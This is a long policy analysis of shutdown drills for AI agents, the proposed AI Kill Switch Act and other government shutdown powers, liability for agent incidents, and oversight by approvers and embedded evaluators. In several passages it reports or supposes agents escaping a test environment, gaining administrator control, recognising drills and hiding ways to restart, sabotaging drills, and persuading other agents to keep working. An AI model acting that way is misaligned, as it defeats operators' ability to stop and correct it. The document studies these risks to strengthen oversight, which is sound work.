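Suppose the shutdown always fails on 2% of tasks, perhaps those in which the agent has delegated work to a supplier's software, and always succeeds on the rest. A developer that tests 300 different tasks chosen at random has a 0.2% chance of missing the fault (0.98^300). If it instead chooses ten tasks at random and tests each 30 times, it still runs 300 trials, but its chance of missing the fault is 82% (0.98^10), because repeating a task always gives the same result.

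Real cases usually fall between these extremes, because timing and the model's random choices make each run slightly different. For example, ShutdownMod gave each model 9,000 requests to stop but drew them from only 150 recorded tasks. A report on a drill should therefore give the number of different tasks as well as the number of trials. If no trial fails, the results can't show how strongly failures cluster by task, so the cautious choice is to base the bound on the number of tasks.

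#### Thousands of agents

A failure rate that seems low for one agent can be too high for a large group. Suppose an operator tries to stop 1,200 agents, about as many as found the message board at OpenAI, with a mechanism that fails for one agent in 1,000. If the failures are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one agent keeps running. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 1,200, the operator would need a failure rate below about one in 23,000. Demonstrating that would take about 70,000 trials with no failures.

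Few developers could run that many realistic drills, so they need to design the shutdown to depend on fewer parts. If every agent reaches the bank through one gateway, closing the gateway stops all their payments, and staff can test it thoroughly. But if the gateway fails to close, all 1,200 agents can keep making payments, so a second mechanism, such as cancelling the credentials, would help. If each mechanism failed 1% of the time and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent with administrator access might disable both, so developers should test for shared weaknesses before multiplying the two rates.

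### What should count as a pass

The developer should set the pass mark before the drill, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever goes wrong. The wholesaler and its software firm might agree on these conditions:

- *Time.* No new payment instruction reaches the bank more than ten seconds after the stop order.
- *Completeness.* The queued payment and the delegated email do not go out, and every credential and token is dead.
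- *Safe state.* The accounts match the bank's records, with no invoice marked as paid when the payment never left.
- *Evidence.* The logs survive the shutdown and show what the agent was doing when it stopped.

The slowest stop matters more than the average, because a payment that goes out during one slow trial costs as much as any other. The wholesaler should also time how long it takes someone to notice the fault and give the order, a delay that a drill would miss if it began with the clerk ready to click.

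What counts as a safe state depends on the agent's work. Stopping the invoice agent between two payments is usually harmless. An agent stopped while moving a database may leave half the records in each place, so stopping it cleanly could mean letting it finish or undo the current step. The pass mark for such an agent might allow a minute for this, provided the operator can still cut the agent off immediately if it starts to do damage.

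#### Who observes

The people who built the shutdown mechanism have a reason to overlook a doubtful result, so someone else should check the records. Tsipursky suggests an outside evaluator, who can verify that access has ended even when the service provider reports no problems. Without one, the wholesaler would have to rely on the software firm's judgment of its own product.

Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood, for evaluations, and ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. A shutdown drill needs both kinds of skill, because a security firm knows how to look for a token that still works after shutdown, while an AI specialist is more likely to notice that an agent has persuaded another agent to continue its work.

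People should do at least some of the checking. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that because of the volume of data, AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their tests. A drill produces much less data than months of training, and a person can read an afternoon's bank log. For longer records, the observer could use AI to search and then check the important entries personally.

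SC Media's commentary proposes that every test should leave a "receipt" recording the version, the configuration and the person who approved it. If the test environment is later found to be faulty, the developer can identify which results to discard. This problem is realistic, since Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to a single issue in one test scenario.

#### When to test again

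A drill's result applies to the system tested, so the developer should run a new drill after changing the model, adding a tool or widening the agent's permissions, before the agent returns to live work. A new model may respond differently to a stop order, as the variation between models in ShutdownMod suggests. A new tool may let the agent queue work somewhere the old drill did not check, and wider permissions may let it create its own credentials. The developer should also repeat the drill after a change of staff or supplier, because the person with authority to stop the agent may no longer know how.

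Repeating 300 trials after every small update would be expensive. A reasonable compromise is to run a short set of drills after routine updates and the full set when the model, tools or permissions change. Tsipursky would accept successful tests as grounds for carefully expanding an agent's authority, and would require a repair after a failed test before the agent gets more authority.

### Objections to drills

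A successful drill may make people overconfident. Staff may choose tasks they know will stop cleanly, and managers may forget that 300 successful trials cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 1%. Publishing this upper bound with the result and letting the evaluator choose the tasks would help. The evaluator can also test the drill by secretly leaving one access token active. If nobody finds it, earlier passes are less trustworthy.

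Drills can also interrupt services, which a hospital can tolerate less easily than a wholesaler. Staff can begin with a test copy, then stop a small part of the live service at a quiet time, with people ready to take over. Testing only the copy would be cheaper, but it may lack a forgotten connection that keeps the real agent running. An untested shutdown may also cause more disruption in an emergency. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations which cannot see how far an AI incident extends may suspend far more of their systems than they need to. Its assessment framework therefore treats containment as something to evaluate in advance.

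The hardest objection to answer is that an agent may recognise a drill, as models may have recognised the ShutdownMod tests. It might then set up a hidden way to come back after being shut down only when it thinks nobody is watching. Unannounced drills during ordinary work are harder to recognise. Developers should also avoid training a model on drill results, because that training could teach it what a drill looks like.

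A better defence is to run drills that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. Human testers can take the agent's place, with the same tools and permissions, and try every way they know to keep working after the stop. If the bank refuses them, it should also refuse an agent that tries the same methods. An agent may still find a method the testers did not think of, and a drill cannot show how many of those remain. SC Media notes that OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that handled their downloads.

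These objections justify limiting what a developer claims after a drill, but they are a weak case for skipping the drill. An untested shutdown has the same hidden faults and probably some obvious ones too.

### Have developers published their results?

It is unclear whether any developer has published the results of a stand-down drill. In November, Tsipursky was still asking which operator could show an independent record of a stopped task, including the delayed work that never ran. OpenAI has described in detail how it stopped its agents in July. But a real emergency tests a shutdown less well than a drill does, because nobody has a complete list of what should have stopped. OpenAI later found a version of its research model that it had missed.

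A useful public result could be a short statement that names the version of the agent and the observer, and gives the number of different tasks tested, every failure and the slowest stop. The developer could keep the details of any weakness private until the repair was complete, while giving the evaluator full access. Customers could then compare products and ask why one supplier had tested 300 tasks and another only ten.

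## Should a government be able to order a shutdown?

No US law on AI lets a government agency stop an AI system that is running. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the Department of Homeland Security that power, and the European Commission has had a related one since August 2026. There is a good case for such a power, because the company that runs a dangerous system may be slow or unwilling to stop it. But the bill as written would let the department order a shutdown on broad grounds and with no end date, and it would not require the company to test beforehand whether its shutdown works.

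### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Its shutdown duties, like its reporting duty, would apply only to companies with an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earns at least $500 million a year. Affiliates' earnings would count towards the total, so a developer could not avoid these duties by selling through a subsidiary.

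Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, each company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- *stop inference*, so that the model produces no more output;
- *terminate user access* to the system;
- *suspend particular access*, by cutting off an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as a risk;
- *shut the system down*, which the bill does not define further.

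CISA, which is part of the department, would write the detailed rule. It would have to consider requiring companies to take graduated measures when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or suspend the whole system. It might also move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would only have to consider these measures, so the final rule could leave them out.

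#### From the order to the appeal

An emergency order would go through five steps.

1. *Finding.* The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. *Order.* The Secretary orders action in proportion to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which can include any of the four actions above.
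3. *Compliance.* As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (the data the system records about its own operation), notifies operators and users, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. *Audit.* CISA verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. The department also reports to Congress, with no deadline.
5. *Appeal.* The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

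Suppose the department orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday and the company asks for reconsideration at noon on Wednesday. The Secretary can take until the following Monday to reply, so the model could be off for a week before the Secretary answers the company's objections. The company could go to court sooner, and the bill doesn't stop the court from suspending the order while it decides.

The bill does not say when an order expires or what a company must show before it restarts the system. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers restarts in some detail, so the department could start from it if Congress added such conditions.

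#### No duty to test

The bill does not require a company to test its shutdown mechanism before an emergency. The company must "maintain" a capability, and the audit comes only after an order. The government could therefore order a shutdown that depends on a mechanism no one has tested.

Two other provisions affect the incentive to test. A company is not in violation because of a technical defect if it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that finds the defect in a drill, but also one that first finds it during an emergency. The definition of a covered incident also excludes structured testing, so a company would not have to report an agent that sabotaged a stand-down drill. Staff may run harder drills if failures stay private, but the department would not learn about those failures.

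The department could partly fill this gap by asking for drill results, since it could subpoena documents without waiting for an incident. It would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. A short amendment requiring regular drills with an outside observer would be more reliable, since the department must renew its rule every year anyway.

#### Where the bill stands

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses in early January and he will have to reintroduce it.

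*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need Republican votes. A veto is possible, since President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

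### Powers in Europe, California and Asia

The Commission's power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act and covers general-purpose models. Perez points out that the power concerns a model's presence on the market. It would be awkward to use against the research model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never put on the market. The Next Web reports that outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission has used the power, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but only the people overseeing the system can use it, and no public authority can order them to.

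S.B. 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. They would also have had to set out in advance when they would do so. Newsom's 2026 executive order asks for recommendations on emergency shutoffs and on independent checks of them. That request does not let the state stop a model, but it does raise the question of independent checks, which H.R. 9917 leaves until after an emergency order.

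Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. The table compares the powers that public authorities have or would have.

| Measure | Who gives the order | What they can order | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
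| H.R. 9917 | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Stopping inference, ending or suspending access, shutdown | Bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Usable since 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea's informatization law | Head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown | In force |
| Vietnam's AI law | Competent state agency | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment of a system | In force since March 2026 |

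A Korean agency can make a request to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no institution exists to exercise it. In Vietnam, the power applies after a serious incident.

### The order against Anthropic

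Even without a kill-switch law, the US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but notes that export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

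The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method. Users had been without the model for 19 days, and the government never published the evidence behind its order.

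The episode also shows how a narrow order can lead to a complete shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to separate the users covered by the order from everyone else, most customers could have kept working. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. That might have helped, although sorting users by nationality is harder.

### The case for a shutdown power

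Supporters make three main arguments. The first is speed. AI systems now carry out transactions and can attack computer networks, so officials cannot spend days looking for a law that fits. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June.

They also want Congress to set the rules in advance, so that companies and officials know who can order a shutdown, on what grounds, and how to challenge the order. The Commerce Department never published its directive against Anthropic or stated the legal basis for it.

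Finally, supporters do not want public safety to depend on a company acting against its own interest. A developer that stops a popular model loses revenue and may lose customers to a competitor, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on outsiders. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups behind the bill, says that no law guarantees a developer is able to shut its system down. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a misbehaving test continue suggests that companies will sometimes misjudge when to stop, even when they have no product to protect.

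These arguments are persuasive in general, but the bill may not deliver what its sponsors promise. They say it addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the problem with Anthropic's models. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so it may fall outside the bill. The bill would probably not have authorised the June order either, because a weakness that researchers find in a model's safeguards is not a covered incident. The bill also leaves export controls in place, so a future government could still use them to stop a model without following the bill's procedures.

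The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That is strong support for requiring developers to be able to stop their systems, but it does not show that voters want the government to decide when to use that capability.

### How an order compares with an injunction

A government without a shutdown power can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A judge examines the evidence before the shutdown, which protects the company better than H.R. 9917 would. But someone has to notice the harm, bring a case and persuade the judge. Perez explains that US federal courts do not grant a preliminary injunction just because irreparable harm is possible.

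Other areas of US law balance speed against prior review in different ways. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor must ask a court for an order. The environmental regulator can issue an emergency order itself if a lawsuit would be impracticable, but the order lasts no more than 60 days. The aviation regulator can ground aircraft immediately. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the type's second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause.

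H.R. 9917 follows the aviation model, in which the order comes first and any court review comes later. But the grounding order let aircraft already in the air land safely, and the regulator lifted it 20 months later, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. H.R. 9917 has no comparable rules for stopping safely or returning to service, and no time limit like the one in environmental law.

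H.R. 9917 would check compliance more strictly than many court orders do, because it requires an audit. When a federal court ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its facial-recognition models, the company confirmed the deletion with its own sworn statement. A company can easily copy a model and hide the copy, so an audit would be an improvement.

### Arguments against it

#### The order could come too late

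The Secretary can act only after finding that an incident has occurred, and may not learn of it for some time. If OpenAI had started its 15-day reporting period on 20 July, when it identified the connection between its agents and Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after Hugging Face cut the agents off.

A government order is therefore a poor substitute for a company's own shutdown, but it could still prevent further harm. For example, an independent audit after such an order might have more quickly found the version of the research model that OpenAI missed in July.

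Congress could also let the department impose temporary limits when there is evidence of a credible risk, the standard the bill already uses for its graduated measures. The government could then issue orders sooner, but it would be wrong more often.

#### The evidence may be thin

The developer holds most of the evidence about an AI system and, when under suspicion, has reason to present it favourably. Officials may instead rely on a single outside report, as they apparently did in June.

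A court can cancel a bad shutdown order, but by then the company's customers and workers may have gone elsewhere. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, for example, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A court blocked the suspension because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second suspension with much the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf, permits for deepwater drilling fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

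Waiting for proof can also be dangerous. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, for example, before anyone had established the cause of its crashes. The best compromise is to make early orders narrow and brief. Perez proposes that each order should name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and expire soon unless officials show again that it is necessary. It should also set conditions for resuming. Officials could then disable a model's hacking tools for two days on evidence that would not justify withdrawing the whole model.

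#### A government could misuse the power

H.R. 9917 uses one definition of an incident for both reports and emergency orders. A broad definition is much riskier for shutdowns than for reporting, where the worst result is usually unnecessary paperwork. The definition includes any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, so officials who disliked a company could probably find an example in any widely used agent.

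The June order shows why companies worry about this. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. This does not prove that the motive was political, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the order was secret and based on disputed evidence.

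The bill's internal checks are weak. Both officials the Secretary must consult serve the president, and the first appeal goes back to the Secretary. The bill also lets the department identify accounts that pose a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. It is unclear whether the company must suspend such an account when no incident has occurred. Congress should clarify this, because an official could use the ambiguity against a critic.

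Supporters can fairly reply that the government already has vaguer powers, and that a statute with defined grounds and a right of appeal would be better. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued shortly before the June order that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Requiring a higher threshold for shutdowns than for reports, and a technical finding from someone independent of the Secretary, would partly meet those conditions.

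#### Hospitals and infrastructure could lose a model they need

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses depending on a model would suffer if the government shut it down. The wholesaler could pay its invoices by hand for a week, but a hospital that uses the same model to schedule operations would find it much harder to manage without it.

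A shutdown can also be dangerous. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut off the engine of a parked oil train because the locomotive was on fire. This dealt with the fire, but the engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died.

H.R. 9917 requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rule, but the section on emergency orders has no such requirement. Users would hear about an order only after the Secretary had issued it. If the problem were limited to another customer's account, suspending that account would leave a hospital that uses the model unaffected. If the whole system had to stop, switching to an earlier version of the model might keep the hospital's service running. Hospitals need a backup anyway, because models also become unavailable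 for ordinary reasons. Before it orders a shutdown, the department should know which essential services use the model and, if the danger allows, give them time to switch.

#### Attackers could seize the switch

A mechanism that can stop a model everywhere is an attractive target for attackers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software aimed at the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. An attacker might not need to break in. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

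Under H.R. 9917, each company would keep its own controls and carry out the department's orders, so there would be no single switch in Washington. The main dangers are a forged order and an intruder in the company's systems. A company could reduce both by confirming each order through a separate channel and requiring two employees to carry it out. The bill does not require these safeguards, but the voluntary standards could include them.

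The objection applies much more strongly to a proposal for processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission. This would allow a shutdown even if the developer refused to cooperate, but anyone who blocked the renewals could disable every such processor.

#### The company may be unable to obey

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the bill would still rely on private companies to carry out orders. Large fines and an audit give a company good reason to comply, but they cannot help one that has lost control of its system. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, describes an AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked its operators out. The article dismisses this scenario as science fiction, but in July OpenAI's agents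 gained administrator control over some of the company's machines.

In that situation, the useful order would go to whoever runs the servers. H.R. 9917 does not expressly cover servers, processors or the power supply, and Perez found no law in force anywhere that does. He proposes extending emergency orders to computing providers, companies that host models, and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. A cloud company could then cut off the affected machines even if the developer could not, though it would need to isolate them first to avoid stopping other customers' work.

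## Who should answer for what an AI agent does?

An organisation should answer for whatever it could have seen and stopped. For an AI agent, that usually means several organisations are answerable. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility for managing an agent's risks, and none of them can make the agent safe alone. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so companies need stronger incentives as well as better technology.

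### A test that reached the internet

The escaped test is an invented case in which an agent broke into a real firm during a hacking exercise. Suppose the AI company had hired a testing firm to build the network for that exercise. The testing firm used rented cloud machines and forgot to close the network's internet connection. An engineer at the AI company started the run with instructions that told the agent it had no internet access. Nobody read the transcript for two months.

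| Party | What it knew | What it could have stopped | What it owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | How well the agent could hack, and that its safeguards were off | The run, at any moment | A check of the connection, live monitoring and prompt notice to the victim |
| Engineer who started the run | What the instructions said about the network | This run | Care in following the company's procedure, and a report of anything odd |
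| Testing firm | How it had set up the network | The agent's route to the internet | A closed network, evidence that it was closed, and its logs |
| Cloud provider | Who rented the machines and how much traffic left them | The machines, once it had reason to suspect an attack | A quick response to complaints, and preserved records |

The testing firm made the original mistake, but the AI company should bear the larger share of the blame. It could have caught the mistake by having a test machine try to load a public web page before the run. It also chose to run a hacking agent without safeguards, and it had the transcript that showed the break-in. The cloud provider had little reason for suspicion, because many of its customers run legitimate security tests. The engineer should answer to her employer for skipping a check only if she had been told to make it.

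The AI company might reply that it hired a specialist so that it would not have to inspect the network itself. This argument is fair between the two companies but much weaker against the victim, who chose neither of them. Suppose the break-in costs the victim $900,000, and a court assigns two-thirds of the blame to the AI company and one-third to the testing firm, which has since gone bankrupt. The victim recovers $600,000 if each company owes only its own share, but the AI company must pay the full $900,000 if each owes the whole amount.

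The second rule gives AI companies a reason to choose careful, insured testers. It could also make them reluctant to hire small independent ones, which would be a loss because much of the expertise is in small organisations.

Anthropic has since placed security requirements on outside evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Such requirements should also specify who checks the boundary between one company's model and another's network. In the simplest arrangement, one named person at each firm would confirm that the connection is closed, and either could cancel the run.

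### When a business uses the agent

In the test, the AI company was both developer and deployer, because it used the agent in its own operations. The wholesaler with the invoice agent is only a deployer. It connected the agent to its bank account and set the $5,000 limit, so it should answer for those choices. In *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, an article for the Governance Institute of Australia, Daniel Popovski argues that deployers need clearly accountable people of their own and should not pass responsibility up the supply chain to the developer.

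A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

However, a deployer can't inspect or retrain the model. If the invoice agent splits payments because of a tendency that fifty other companies' agents share, the AI company is much better placed to find and correct it. The wholesaler should still answer for failing to notice split payments in its own bank records. A user's responsibility is narrower still. The clerk who tells the agent to clear the backlog answers for that instruction and for ignoring any warning on her screen, but not for the agent's permissions, which she did not choose. A user who deliberately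 tells an agent to commit fraud is responsible for the fraud.

### What makes an overseer accountable

A job title alone doesn't make anyone accountable. The wholesaler's finance manager can reasonably answer for the invoice agent if five conditions hold:

- *A name.* One person holds the role, with a named deputy for nights and holidays. If a committee shares it, each member can assume that another is watching.
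- *Authority to stop the work.* She can use her power to halt the agent without being punished for a reasonable false alarm.
- *Information and time.* She has time in her working day to read the bank's records, and not only access to them.
- *A record of decisions.* When a warning arrives, she writes down what she decided and why, including when she lets the agent continue.
- *A consequence for neglect.* If she ignores warnings, it affects her pay or her position.

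The record matters most when someone decides to do nothing, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. A written reason lets a reviewer tell a sensible judgement that turned out badly from carelessness, and it protects staff who were careful.

Popovski proposes that boards and executives approve a statement of authority for each agent. The statement would list the decisions the agent may make, its limits, the events that require escalation and the matters reserved for people. For the invoice agent, this could fit on one page. After an incident, the finance manager could use it to check whether the agent had exceeded its authority or the board had given it too much.

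### Why approving each step is not enough

Many agents ask a person to approve their actions one at a time, which can produce more requests than that person can properly check. Suppose the invoice agent handles 600 invoices a month and asks the clerk for approval five times per invoice. That makes 3,000 requests a month, or 150 per working day. Checking each one properly for two minutes would take five hours a day. At five seconds each, the clerk would finish in under 13 minutes but would not have time to compare anything with an order. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, she has to spot about three errors a month among 3,000 requests.

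People in this position tend to stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. They may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this bias by asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

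Training may not prevent automation bias. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects novices and experts alike and that instructions do not prevent it.

The evidence on agents is thinner and comes mainly from a company that sells them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to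 have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in, which may be better oversight. All of these people were using a coding tool, and a clerk who uses an agent to handle payments might behave differently.

A business can get more from human approval by asking for it less often. The invoice agent could run freely within limits enforced in code and ask the clerk only about new bank details, payments above $5,000 and suppliers whose payments add up to more than $5,000 in a day. The daily limit would catch a bill split into smaller payments. The clerk should see the original invoice and order, because an agent that has misread an invoice will also summarise it wrongly.

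The wholesaler can also measure how well approval works. Airport security systems show screeners fake images of weapons among the real bags to test whether they are paying attention. The finance manager could likewise add a few false invoices each month and count how many the clerk rejects. If the clerk approves most of them, the company should not treat her approval as a safeguard, and the design of her job is probably at fault.

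### Oversight duties in law and in the White House accord

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between developers and deployers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these and other high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, and neither article would cover the invoice agent.

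Article 26 nearly meets the first three of the finance manager's conditions, but it sets no personal penalty for an overseer who neglects the job. Article 14 also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings, awareness is unlikely to be enough, and a developer would do better to reduce the number of decisions a person has to check.

Under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA in the United States, senior leaders sign off, which puts the decision with someone who can delay a project. The engineer who starts a test may feel that she cannot. But an executive can sign without reading, so a signature would mean more if it had to come with specific evidence, such as the result of the attempt to load a public web page from the test network.

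The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, reaches higher in the company. It is voluntary and one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its wording, which commits each company to four layers of control:

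1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

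The fourth layer is potentially the most valuable, because a board can replace a chief executive who ignores a warning. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The four layers also don't include publishing the results, so outsiders may not learn whether an auditor found a problem. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

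Some legislation on audits is more specific. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors, where people can also report misconduct by auditors. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would create a market for independent checks and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers to the field.

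Investors may also push companies towards audits. Miles Brundage (2026), a former OpenAI policy chief who now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. He told Fortune (2026) that once AI companies sell shares to the public, failing to hire auditors could expose them to shareholder lawsuits if an accident hurts the share price. Such lawsuits would protect shareholders more directly than the victims of a break-in, but both groups benefit if an audit finds the fault before it causes harm.

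### Evaluators inside AI companies

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited use of the model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their conclusions less reliable. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Even METR, which had unusual access for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, received a more complete set of transcripts only on its third and last visit.

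An embedded evaluator works inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon followed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the information removed.

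Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. At the lowest of its three levels, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report at this level. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

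Anthropic compares its six independent evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot choose its examiner or send one away, and the two arrangements also differ in scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still prefers the arrangement to none, and suggests judging it by whether the number of evaluators grows with the models' abilities.

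OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, involves more organisations but appears to give each of them less freedom. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the work:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
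| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

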